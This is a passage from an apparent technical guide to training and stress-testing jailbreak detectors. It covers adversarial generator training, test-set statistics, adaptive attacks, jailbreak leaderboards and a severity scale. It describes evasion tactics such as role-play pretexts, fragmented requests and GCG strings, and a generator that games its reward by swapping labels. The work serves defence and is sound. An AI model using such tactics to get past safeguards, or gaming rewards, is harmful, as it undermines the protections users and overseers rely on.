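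Cunningham and colleagues compare its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from a year earlier, but their own rebuilt version of the older pair refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of the apparent improvement came from something other than the new architecture. The 0.05% figure comes from a trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models with a larger safety margin, such as Claude Fable 5, may refuse more.

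The final system depends on a change in how the researchers trained the probe. An answer that ends in harm may have a perfectly harmless beginning, and a standard loss would penalize the probe for giving that beginning a low score. They averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time, then weighted each position's loss by

$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\bar z_j/\tau}}$$

Here *z̄<sub>t</sub>* is the averaged score at position *t*, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. If three positions score −2, 0 and 3 and τ is 1, their weights are about 0.01, 0.05 and 0.95. Training therefore depends mostly on the part that looks harmful and very little on the harmless beginning. The weighting also heavily penalizes a confident false alarm in a harmless answer.

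The probe learned from the same data as the separate classifiers but needed only about a quarter of it, and adding more did not help. The probe and a separate classifier also made less similar mistakes than two separate classifiers did, so combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone. This improvement came from the architecture and required no new attacks.

### Rewarding the generator for the detector's mistakes

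In these systems, the developer decides which disguises the generator should use. Adversarial training instead bases that choice on the detector's mistakes. In each round, the generator rewrites seeds, the detector classifies the variants, and the developer retrains the detector on the ones it got wrong. The developer also trains the generator to write more variants like these.

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, express this as a game in which one player minimizes a quantity and the other maximizes it:

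$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb E_{\tilde x\sim p_\phi(\cdot\mid x,y)}\left[-\log p_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)\right]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(p_\phi\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- *x* is a seed, *y* is its label (harmful or harmless), and *x̃* is a variant of the seed.
- *p<sub>φ</sub>* is the generator's probability distribution over variants, and φ stands for the generator's weights.
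- *p<sub>θ</sub>*(*y* | *x̃*) is the probability that the detector, with weights θ, gives to the label *y*.
- 𝔼 is the average over the generator's variants.
- *p*<sub>ref</sub> is the distribution of a reference generator, usually the one from before training.
- *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far the generator has moved from the reference, and β sets the penalty for moving.

The expression inside the brackets is the detector's loss. It is about 0.1 when the detector gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when that probability is 0.1. The detector's training lowers this loss and the generator's training raises it.

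For a fixed detector, the best generator multiplies the reference probability of each variant by

$$p_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)^{-1/\beta}$$

and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference generator is equally likely to write two variants, and the detector gives them correct-label probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. With β at 1, the trained generator will write the first variant nine times as often as the second. With β at 2, it will write it three times as often. A small β lets the generator pursue the detector's weaknesses aggressively, while a large one keeps it close to its original behaviour.

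Deng and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β, the two players converge on a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. The proof assumes a finite set of possible texts and a detector that never gives any label a probability too close to zero. It also assumes each update is an exact best response, which neural network training can't guarantee.

The equilibrium means only that the detector is doing as well as it can against this generator, which may never produce the attacks that people will invent. The formula also assumes that every variant keeps its seed's label.

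### DuoGuard

Deng and colleagues trained DuoGuard this way to detect harmful content in English, French, German and Spanish. Its classifier has only 500 million parameters, and its generator is an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B. The team started with about 2.06 million public examples, 81.4% of them in English.

The generator writes eight variants of each seed, using different instructions for harmful and harmless seeds. The variants that the classifier gets wrong go into the classifier's training set. The researchers also train the generator by direct preference optimization, using the misclassified variants as preferred examples and the correctly classified ones as rejected examples. They retrain the classifier from scratch each round on all the data collected so far, which should help it retain what it learned in earlier rounds.

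These are the F1 scores, in per cent, on English benchmarks. Llama Guard 3 is a detector from Meta, here in its 8-billion-parameter version.

| Benchmark | DuoGuard | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| XSTest | 82.3 | 88.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.8 | 79.0 |
| ToxicChat | 70.1 | 54.0 |
| BeaverTails | 86.1 | 70.1 |
| RTP-LX | 91.7 | 48.5 |
| XSafety | 48.5 | 40.5 |
| Mean | 74.9 | 63.4 |

This is impressive for such a small model, which also runs more than three times as fast. However, RTP-LX alone accounts for over 60% of the gain, and without it the mean advantage falls from 11.5 points to about 5. DuoGuard did worse on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones. The benchmarks cover harmful content in general, so they do not directly test jailbreak detection.

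It is hard to tell how much the learning generator contributed. Scores in French, German and Spanish rose substantially after the first round, but according to the published algorithm, the generator had not yet had any adversarial training when it wrote that round's variants. Only 13% of those synthetic examples were in English, so much of the gain could come simply from more data in the other three languages. A fair test would compare the trained generator's variants with the same number from the untrained one, in the same mix of languages.

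The finished dataset seems useful for other models. Llama 3.2 1B reached a mean F1 of 75.7 in English when trained on DuoGuard's data. Meta's smallest Llama Guard 3, which has the same base model, reached 45.2. But the two training sets differ in their human-written examples as well as their synthetic ones.

### How the loop fails

Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) tried a similar loop at Apple and were unusually open about its failures in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*. Their classifier has 300 million parameters, and their generator is an uncensored model based on Mistral 7B.

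They first fine-tuned the generator on examples that the small classifier found difficult. They dropped the 20% of examples with the highest loss, which were likely to be errors or outliers, and kept the remaining examples that were harder than average. The fine-tuned generator then wrote 10,000 new examples for training the classifier.

Next, they trained the generator by reinforcement learning, with the classifier's loss as the reward. They used GRPO, a method that scores each output relative to others in the same batch:

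$$R_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the classifier's loss on variant *i*, and the mean and standard deviation come from the batch. The generator is rewarded for variants that are harder for the classifier than the others in the batch, and separately penalised for moving too far from its previous version.

The table shows results on ToxicChat, a public set of chatbot prompts. AUPR is the area under the curve of precision against detection rate, so it summarizes performance across all thresholds, while F1 measures it at a single threshold.

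| Training data | F1 | AUPR |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cleaned public data | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| Plus variants from the fine-tuned generator | 0.572 | 0.783 |
| Plus variants after one round of reinforcement learning | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| Plus variants after two rounds | 0.470 | 0.694 |

Fine-tuning the generator improved the classifier's ranking of prompts but worsened its decisions at the threshold used. Reinforcement learning then lowered both scores on this benchmark, with a much larger drop in the second round than in the first. The paper nevertheless presents adversarial training as a success.

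When Ilin and colleagues read the generated text, they found that the generator had been writing harmful prompts when asked for harmless ones, and vice versa. Swapping them is an easy way to earn reward. Suppose the library's generator must write an attack. A well-disguised request for the ending might get a harmful score of 0.3 from the detector, which gives a reward of about 1.2. A plain question about opening hours, labelled "attack", might score 0.02 and earn about 3.9. The detector is right about the second prompt, but the reward is calculated as if it had made a serious mistake.

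Even without a reward, keeping only the variants the detector appears to get wrong concentrates label errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 variants have the wrong label and the detector judges the actual content correctly 90% of the time. It will make 95 real mistakes on the 950 correctly labelled variants and disagree with the label on 45 of the other 50. The developer adds these 140 variants to the training set, and 32% of them are mislabelled, compared with 5% before selection. Label checks therefore matter more in this loop than in ordinary rewriting, and they should come before the reward.

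The generator can also settle on one trick. If the proofreader story fools the detector, every variant may soon become a proofreader story, and retraining will fix only that weakness. In a more extreme case, the text stops making sense. Ilin and colleagues saw the generator collapse quickly when they used reinforcement learning methods that constrained it less and the rewards lacked variety. The degraded output included long rows of asterisks and nearly identical comments in computer code. They also found that an undertrained classifier lets the generator earn reward with trivial examples, so they recommend first training the classifier for at least three passes through the data.

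A penalty for moving away from the reference model helps prevent nonsense, but it doesn't guarantee variety. The developer could also penalize similarity to earlier variants, as IMAGINE does, or require each round to cover a range of tactics.

In another experiment by Ilin and colleagues, a much simpler method did better than reinforcement learning. From a million augmented prompts, they kept only those whose embeddings were close to real ToxicChat examples. F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.77, and AUPR from 0.56 to 0.79. The method needs real examples that resemble the expected traffic, so it helps little against attacks unlike any of those examples. But for matching a known kind of traffic, selecting prompts this way appears to be a better first step than training a learning generator.

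### Do new attacks reuse old skills?

Broad training would work best if new attacks were mostly new combinations of known skills, such as inventing a fictional setting, splitting up a request or encoding text. A developer could then train a detector to recognize each skill and hope that it also detects unfamiliar combinations.

Sharma and colleagues found that more kinds of augmentation generally helped, which is consistent with this idea. Their results on held-out techniques are also consistent with it, but only partly, because the same team designed both the training techniques and the test attacks. A stronger test would train a detector only on skills known before a certain date and measure how well it catches attacks invented later.

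The attacks that defeated the first Constitutional Classifiers are a more realistic example. Cunningham and colleagues noticed that when the model reassembled a fragmented request, the result often resembled the ciphers that their input classifiers could already block. The attack reused a known skill, but that skill became visible only after the model had started answering. A detector that reads only the prompt would have missed it, no matter how many ciphers it had been trained on.

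Other attacks don't fit the idea as well. GCG searches automatically for strings of characters that make a model comply, and these strings often look like gibberish. Piet and colleagues' retrained detector missed most of them, and training on combinations of role-play and translation would probably not have helped it catch them.

No list of prompting skills covers every weakness. An attacker may split a harmful task into individually harmless questions and ask them in separate conversations, leaving nothing to flag for a detector that scores one exchange at a time. Software errors can also make a good detector fail. During the bug bounty, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the system had a fault that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

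Skilled attackers can also keep searching for jailbreaks. No participant in Cunningham and colleagues' bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system that runs a small model first. Experts outside the programme did find one, but it took considerable effort and automated tools.

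## Stress-testing a detector with generated attacks

A developer can also use generated attacks to find out what a detector misses. Making a test set takes much the same work as making a training set, but mistakes are harder to notice because a badly made test usually makes the detector look better than it is.

### Splitting the seeds before rewriting

Suppose a developer rewrites 50 seeds into 20 variants each, trains a detector on a random 80% of the 1,000 variants, and tests it on the rest. Each test variant will then have, on average, about 15 variants of the same seed in the training set. If one seed is the library's proofreader story, the detector will have been trained on that story many times and can pass the test on its variants through memorization.

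To avoid this, the developer should divide the seeds into training and test groups first, then rewrite each group separately. A seed's benign counterparts and near-copies should stay in its group. In a collection with as many near-duplicates as AdvBench, a random split would separate many seeds from their near-copies.

Retrieval can leak training material into the test set even when the seeds are split. Generators often receive retrieved examples along with the seed. If a generator receives training attacks with a test seed, it can copy phrases from those attacks into the test set. Retrieval can also return the same source document for seeds from different groups. The developer therefore has to split the retrieval store as well as the seeds.

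Seeds from different groups can still share a goal or a tactic. To measure how a detector handles new ones, the developer has to hold them out deliberately. With 50 goals and 40 tactics, setting aside 10 goals and 8 tactics divides the 2,000 possible prompts like this:

| | 32 training tactics | 8 held-out tactics |
|---|---:|---:|
| 40 training goals | 1,280 (training set) | 320 |
| 10 held-out goals | 320 | 80 |

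The 320 prompts at the bottom left test known tactics with new requests. This is the easier problem, and the one jailbreak proliferation addresses. The 320 at the top right test new tactics. A detector could do well on one group and badly on the other, so the developer shouldn't average the two scores. Holding out an entire dataset is a stricter test because it also changes who or what wrote the prompts.

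### Why 1,000 variants can be worth only 95

Variants of one seed tend to succeed or fail together. If a detector misses one version of the proofreader story, it will probably miss others, so a second miss adds little information.

Statisticians measure this with the within-seed correlation, ρ. It is 0 if the result for one variant doesn't help predict the result for another from the same seed, and 1 if all variants of a seed get the same result. Suppose a detector misses 5% of variants overall and ρ is 0.5. When it misses one variant, it will miss another from the same seed just over half the time.

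The design effect is the factor by which this correlation increases the variance of the measured detection rate. With *m* variants per seed, it is

$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho$$

For 20 variants per seed and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. Dividing 1,000 variants by 10.5 leaves about 95 effective observations. (The formula for correlated judges, used earlier to count independent opinions, is the same calculation.)

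The 95% margin of error for a detection rate *d* is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{d(1-d)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

At a detection rate of 95%, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 independent observations and about 4.4 points with 95 effective observations.

Writing more variants of the same seeds barely helps, as these examples show. They all assume a correlation of 0.5 and a detection rate of 95%.

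| Seeds | Variants per seed | Total variants | Effective observations | Margin of error (points) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 95 | 4.4 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 99 | 4.3 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 333 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.4 |

Fifty seeds provide at most 50 ÷ 0.5 = 100 effective observations, however many variants the developer writes. Finding another 150 seeds is therefore much more useful than writing another 4,000 variants.

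Perfect scores need the same caution. If a detector catches all of 1,000 independent attacks, its true miss rate is probably below 0.3%. With 95 effective observations, it could be as high as about 3%.

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. The real value is probably higher when the generator changes only the wording and lower when it changes the tactic. A developer can avoid estimating it by using a cluster bootstrap, which draws 50 seeds at random from the original 50, with repeats allowed, calculates the detection rate on all their variants, and does this a few thousand times. The spread of these rates gives the margin of error. This margin may still be too small, because variants of different seeds can share a tactic and usually share a generator.

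### Choosing the threshold and breaking down the results

Detection rates are comparable only at the same false-positive rate. The developer should choose an acceptable false-positive rate in advance, find the threshold that produces it on one set of harmless prompts, and confirm the rate on another set. Adjusting the threshold after seeing the test attacks would inflate the measured detection rate.

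Measuring a low false-positive rate takes many harmless prompts. A detector with a true rate of 0.1% will flag 10 of 10,000 harmless prompts on average, but could easily flag 5 or 15 by chance.

The test also needs benign counterparts to the attacks, with results reported separately from those for ordinary prompts. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark on national security and public safety, pairs each of its more than 1,010 expert-written adversarial prompts with a harmless one. It scores models rather than detectors, but the same pairing would show whether a detector catches attacks only because it flags everything on the topic.

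An overall detection rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a test of 1,000 variants produces these results:

| Tactic | Variants | Detected | Detection rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Role-play | 600 | 594 | 99% |
| False pretext | 300 | 291 | 97% |
| Encoding | 60 | 51 | 85% |
| Request split over several turns | 40 | 14 | 35% |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The overall rate is 95% mainly because the developer generated so many role-play prompts. If each tactic counted equally, the rate would be 79%. Neither number predicts how the detector will do against real attackers, who will choose their own mix of tactics and may well prefer the last one.

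The developer should also break down the results by harmful goal, since a detector might recognize role-play about malware but miss it when the request concerns chemical weapons. Small groups need more seeds. At 20 variants per seed, the 40 split requests come from only two seeds, so the 35% figure is very weak evidence. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, plans to implement and validate attacks for every branch of its jailbreak taxonomy, which would help prevent common tactics from dominating the results.

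Running the plain request behind each variant is also useful, because if the detector misses both, the tactic didn't cause the miss. MLCommons made a related comparison for whole models and found them vulnerable to jailbreaks even when their baseline scores were strong.

### What people should check

People should read a sample of the variants, because mislabelled prompts can make the measured detection rate too low or too high. Suppose a detector misses 50 of 1,000 variants, but 30 of those 50 had lost their harmful goal during rewriting. The detector was right to let those 30 through, so its true detection rate is 950 out of 970, or 97.9%, rather than 95%. But if a detector flags anything that looks like role-play, it will also flag role-play prompts that have lost their harmful goal, and the test will count these false alarms as successes.

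The developer should therefore check the detected variants as well as the missed ones. Checking only the misses would remove errors that lower the detector's score but leave those that raise it. If there are few misses, reviewers can read them all, along with a random sample of the detected variants. The sample should cover as many seeds as possible, since one variant from each of 50 seeds is more informative than 50 variants from two seeds. The reviewers shouldn't see the detector's verdict, and at least two should label each prompt, because annotators often disagree about jailbreaks.

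### Fixed and adaptive tests

A developer can do all of this with a fixed test set, by writing the prompts in advance and running every detector on the same ones. In an adaptive test, the tester chooses the next attack based on how the detector has responded so far.

Fixed tests are good for comparing detectors and for checking that an update hasn't brought back an old weakness. They become less informative once a developer retrains a detector on the prompts it missed, because a higher score on the same set may only mean that the detector has learned those prompts. Scale AI keeps some of its prompts private for a similar reason.

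A high score on a fixed test is weak evidence that a detector will do well on an adaptive one. The fixed test measures the average result over attacks chosen beforehand, while an adaptive tester needs to find only one weakness and can then keep using it. For the detector with a 5% miss rate and a within-seed correlation of 0.5, a tester who tries unrelated attacks will need about 20 attempts on average to get one past it. If the tester then writes variants of that attack, just over half of them will get through, even though the detector still scores 95% on the fixed test.

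Zymet and colleagues measured such a difference on Llama-3-70B's own safeguards. Their most aggressive adaptive selector succeeded about five times as often as random selection. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to defeat twelve published defences.

A recent test of four leading models illustrates how far a clean result can be trusted. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the security research nonprofit FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones per model. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

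| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Above $14,200 |

These large differences are useful to anyone choosing a model. But FAR.AI co-founder Gleave writes that a universal jailbreak has also got cyberattack assistance from GPT-5.6 Sol. That doesn't contradict the table, since FAR.AI tested combinations of known techniques and calls its standard "a floor, not a ceiling". The choice of combinations also mattered a great deal. On Grok 4.5, the random attacks yielded 63 universal jailbreaks, while half as many expert-guided attacks yielded 385.

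Adaptive tests cost more and are hard to repeat exactly, and a failure to find an attack may only mean that the tester was unskilled or ran out of money. A report on an adaptive test should therefore include the number of attempts, the time and money spent, and what the tester could see. A tester who sees the detector's exact score can notice small improvements that would be hidden from one who sees only "blocked".

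Some organizations already report the number of attacks along with the success rate. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, measures how often attackers can take over a model by hiding instructions in the content it processes. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives a rate of 2.3% "within 15 attacks" for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The 2.3% would be hard to interpret without the number of attacks. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, which a test with one attempt per prompt would miss.

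### Counting misses and judging severity

Suppose two detectors each catch 95% of 1,000 variants. The 50 prompts that the first misses obtain only what a search engine would provide. The 50 that the second misses are wordings of a single technique that anyone can copy and that gives full access to the model's hacking skills. The second detector is far more dangerous to rely on, even though both have the same detection rate.

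In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a draft scale for rating such differences. Its Jailbreak Rating Framework covers cybersecurity only. As Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes it, a jailbreak gets four scores from 0 to 3:

| | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
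| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | Similar to the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs constant steering by an expert | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

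The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Together they give a rating from low to critical, but capability gain limits how far the other scores can raise or lower it. In the library, a trick that reveals the ending of a famous novel would score 0 for capability gain, because readers can find that ending elsewhere. If the same trick revealed the ending of an unpublished manuscript, it would score higher, regardless of how many wordings of it the detector had missed.

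A score also depends on its date, because it measures a jailbreak's advantage over the models and tools available at the time. A jailbreak that offers a real advantage in 2026 may offer none in 2028. Developers who keep a record of missed attacks should note the date and the tools they compared against.

The framework rates only successful jailbreaks, so the developer first has to check whether the guarded model gives the forbidden help. Ease of discovery is also hard to score for generated attacks, because the developer's generator may have found an attack easily but with access to the detector that an outsider wouldn't have.

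The system is still a draft, and the Forum advises against relying on it before the comment period ends on December 21, 2026. The draft closely resembles a scale that Anthropic proposed in July 2026. According to SecurityBrief UK, that scale ran from CJS-0 to CJS-4 and also used four measures. Kumari reports that Microsoft similarly considers an incident's severity to depend on its consequences, such as unauthorized access, and not on the technique alone. Even if the details change, it would still help developers to group their misses by technique and rate each group, as well as reporting the total.

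### What Vassilev's proof implies for testing

It is plausible that no detector could ever pass every possible test, but the mathematical proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) doesn't establish this. Vassilev works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose announcement quotes him as saying that "no finite set of guardrails" is universally robust against adversarial prompts.

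The argument, as Vassilev sets it out in a preprint from December 2025, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which concerns true mathematical statements that a given set of rules can't prove. It goes as follows:

1. Take a forbidden prompt *x* and the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits".
2. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text. The statement must therefore be true of some of them.
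3. Suppose a checker could confirm a proof of the statement for one of these prompts. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker confirms the statement.
4. This program would be short. It has to store the number *n*, which takes about log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits, and the rest of its code has a fixed length. If *n* is a million, storing it takes only 20 bits.
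5. For a large enough *n*, a program shorter than *n* bits would therefore output a prompt that no program so short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never confirm the statement.

The statement that the checker can't confirm is about program length, and a detector can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program that outputs it. Vassilev even defines the forbidden prompts as those that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks". He then concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but no step in the proof connects the two claims.

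A detector whose only rule is to block every prompt is a simple counterexample, because no attack gets past it. Nobody would want to use it, but it shows that any valid proof of this kind must also require the detector to let harmless prompts through. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) includes such a requirement. It proves that no wrapper (a defence placed around a model) can eliminate all failures if it is continuous and preserves the model's usefulness. Continuity means roughly that small changes to a prompt have only small effects on what the wrapper does. A detector that either blocks a prompt or lets it through changes abruptly at its threshold, so this theorem may not cover it.

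Vassilev also offers a version for real models, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list with the right label for each could exist in principle, but it would be too long for anyone to write. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>500</sup> possible prompts of 100 tokens. Vassilev is right that no organization can test them all, but this follows from counting the prompts and doesn't require Gödel's results.

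Even if the proof were sound, it would imply only that at least one successful attack exists. It doesn't estimate how many there are or how much effort it would take to find one, and Vassilev himself points out that it doesn't show attackers how to do so. So it is no reason to treat all detectors as equally weak or to stop measuring them.

Vassilev's practical advice doesn't depend on the proof. He recommends constant red-teaming, updating the guardrails whenever it finds a weakness, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The goal is to make finding a new attack require more resources than attackers have. Developers can track progress by repeating an adaptive test after each update and recording the resources the first successful attack required.

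## How a detector can learn the generator's style instead of harmful intent

If one generator wrote the attacks for both training and testing, and people wrote the harmless prompts, a detector can classify nearly every test prompt correctly by recognizing the generator's style. Peng and colleagues' rapid-response data, for example, had roughly this split between generated attacks and human-written harmless prompts.

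Suppose that in the library, the generator's proofreaders always introduce themselves, mention a deadline and write in complete sentences, while real readers type things like "is ch 9 worth reading". A detector could separate the two groups by punctuation alone. It would then let through a reader who types "im the proofreader whats the ending". Punctuation would be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable link to harmful intent.

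### A detector with two features

Suppose a detector uses only two features of a prompt: whether it shows the generator's style, and whether it contains an intent cue, such as a request for hidden text. Half of the training prompts are attacks. The features are independent within each class, so knowing that an attack shows the style doesn't help predict whether it contains the cue.

| Feature | Share of attacks | Share of harmless prompts | Likelihood ratio | Logarithm |
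|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Generator style | 95% | 5% | 19 | 2.94 |
| Intent cue | 80% | 20% | 4 | 1.39 |

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a feature is in attacks than in harmless prompts. If a feature is missing, its logarithm counts against the prompt being an attack, because 5% of attacks and 95% of harmless prompts lack the style, which gives a ratio of 1/19. Independent features multiply their ratios, so their logarithms add:

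$$\text{score}=\pm\ln 19\pm\ln 4$$

With equal classes, the detector makes the fewest errors if it flags every prompt with a score above zero.

| Generator style | Intent cue | Score | Result |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Yes | Yes | 4.33 | Flagged |
| Yes | No | 1.56 | Flagged |
| No | Yes | −1.56 | Allowed |
| No | No | −4.33 | Allowed |

The detector's decision always follows style, regardless of the intent cue. On data like the training set, it catches 95% of attacks with a 5% false-positive rate, whereas the intent cue alone would catch 80% with a 20% false-positive rate. Style is the best basis for classifying this data, so relying on it is not a training error. A logistic regression trained on enough of this data would learn the same weights.

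Now suppose people write the attacks, and only 5% of them show the generator's style. The detection rate falls to 5%, even though 80% of these attacks still contain the intent cue. The detector also flags 5% of ordinary harmless prompts, so at this threshold it is no better than chance. And it flags every harmless prompt written in the generator's style, including questions that people asked a chatbot to tidy up.

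Lowering the threshold to −2 would help because the detector would then flag any prompt with either feature. It would catch 81% of the human-written attacks but also flag 24% of harmless prompts, compared with 80% and 20% for a detector that ignored style. At the original threshold, the detection rate falls from 95% on generated attacks to 5% on human-written ones, but AUC falls only from 0.98 to 0.77, so AUC alone understates the problem.

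Real detectors use many features, and several weak signs of intent can outweigh a strong sign of style. Three independent cues as strong as the one in the example would add up to 4.16, enough to outweigh the absence of the style. The example shows how the failure happens, but the size of the failure in practice depends on how recognizable generators' styles are and how much detectors rely on them.

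### How recognizable language models are

A trained classifier can easily tell language models apart by their answers. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, then trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each model. On new answers, the classifier identified the correct model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

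Much of the style lies in word choice. When the researchers removed punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words of each answer, accuracy was still 88.9%. Formatting is also distinctive on its own. When they replaced all the ordinary text with a placeholder, leaving only the headings, lists, bold type and similar elements, accuracy was 73.1%.

Some obvious remedies have little effect. In a test of four smaller models, Sun and colleagues asked for answers of at most 100 words in a single paragraph, and a classifier's accuracy at telling the models apart fell only from 96.3% to 93.0%. Asking for plain text without formatting lowered it to 91.4%. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, also seems to leave most of its style in place. A classifier that tried to identify which of five temperatures had produced each of one model's answers was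 right only 37.9% of the time.

A model's style also remains detectable after rewriting. The researchers had GPT-4o mini paraphrase every answer, then trained a new classifier on the paraphrases. It still identified which model wrote the original answer 91.4% of the time. Accuracy was 91.8% after translation into Chinese and 58.1% after each answer was summarized in one paragraph. The models must therefore differ partly in content, not just in wording.

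These experiments used answers to ordinary questions, not attack prompts. A generator that rewrites a seed has less freedom than a model answering a question, so its style might be weaker. The classifier also distinguished between the outputs of different models, whereas a jailbreak detector would learn to distinguish a generator's text from human writing. Still, the results make it plausible that a detector trained on thousands of examples would pick up a generator's style if that style predicted the label.

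In an earlier and more direct test of rewriting, *A Ship of Theseus*, Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to identify which of seven authors, one human and six language models, had written a text, then had ChatGPT paraphrase the test texts. When the original author counted as the right answer, the best classifier's F1 score fell from 0.77 to 0.33, an average drop of 57.1%. When ChatGPT counted as the author of everything it had paraphrased, the drop was only 6.9%. Most of the change came with the first paraphrase, and two more rounds made little difference.

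Tripto and colleagues trained their classifiers on the original texts, while Sun's team later trained new ones on the paraphrases and found that the original model's style survives. Both results can hold because a paraphrase can carry strong signs of the model that wrote it and fainter signs of the model that wrote the original. Passing generated attacks through another model therefore won't reliably remove the generator's style. If only the attacks go through the second model, its style becomes a shortcut for the detector too.

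Rewriting also makes texts more alike. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had language models polish human-written texts. The meaning barely changed, and 87% of the rewrites had a cosine similarity to the original above 0.95. But differences between writers shrank, and the variance of a writing-complexity score fell by 21% to 50%. Varied human seeds can therefore produce rather uniform variants. Asking for variety instead of polish may make the variants less uniform, but they could still share an obvious trait. In Rad and colleagues' GRAID data, for example, rewriting made the sentences much longer.

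### Detectors that react to wording

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, showed that probes can learn patterns of wording instead of harm. They trained probes on the activations of models from three families to separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions. Accuracy was above 98% on new examples from the same datasets, but often very low on other datasets. Probes trained on one of two sets of harmful requests caught between 0% and 30.5% of the requests in HarmBench, and between 0.4% and 43.4% of those in AdvBench.

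Naive Bayes, a much cruder classifier, did almost as well on the familiar datasets, with more than 95% accuracy on most of them. It adds up evidence from single words and short phrases, as in the two-feature example. The datasets evidently contained easy verbal clues, which the probes could have used too.

To test whether the probes detected harmful intent, the researchers asked GPT-4o to make the harmful requests harmless while keeping their length and grammar. A request to make a bomb might become a request to make bread. The probes recognized only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o paraphrased some of the harmless prompts to break up the original sentence patterns, the probes recognized 83% to 100% of them. Alarming words also caused errors. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of a set of innocent questions containing such words, for instance about how to kill a computer process.

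The first result is strong evidence that the sentence pattern influenced the probes, because they still flagged most of the prompts after the harmful content was removed. The paraphrasing result is less clear because the harmless training prompts in that test came from Alpaca, a dataset written by an OpenAI model. GPT-4o's paraphrases may have looked harmless partly because they resembled Alpaca's style.

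The training data also had few harmless prompts resembling the harmful ones, so training did little to make the probes distinguish the two. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model's activations lack information about harm. Wang and colleagues also used plain harmful requests without jailbreak tactics and did not compare generators. Their experiment does show that a detector can be almost perfect on its own datasets while relying heavily on features unrelated to harm.

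### Leaving one dataset out

Fomin (2026), who works at the AI agent security company Zenity, measured the problem on a larger scale in *When Benchmarks Lie*. He combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include jailbreaks, plain harmful requests, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material a model will read, such as an email. The harmless prompts include ordinary instructions and emails from the energy company Enron.

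His main detector was a linear probe on the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and he tested it in two ways. Five-fold cross-validation mixes all the datasets, divides the prompts into five parts, and tests on each part after training on the other four. The training set therefore contains many prompts from the same dataset as each test prompt. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation tests on each dataset after training on all the others.

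| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, unseen datasets |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

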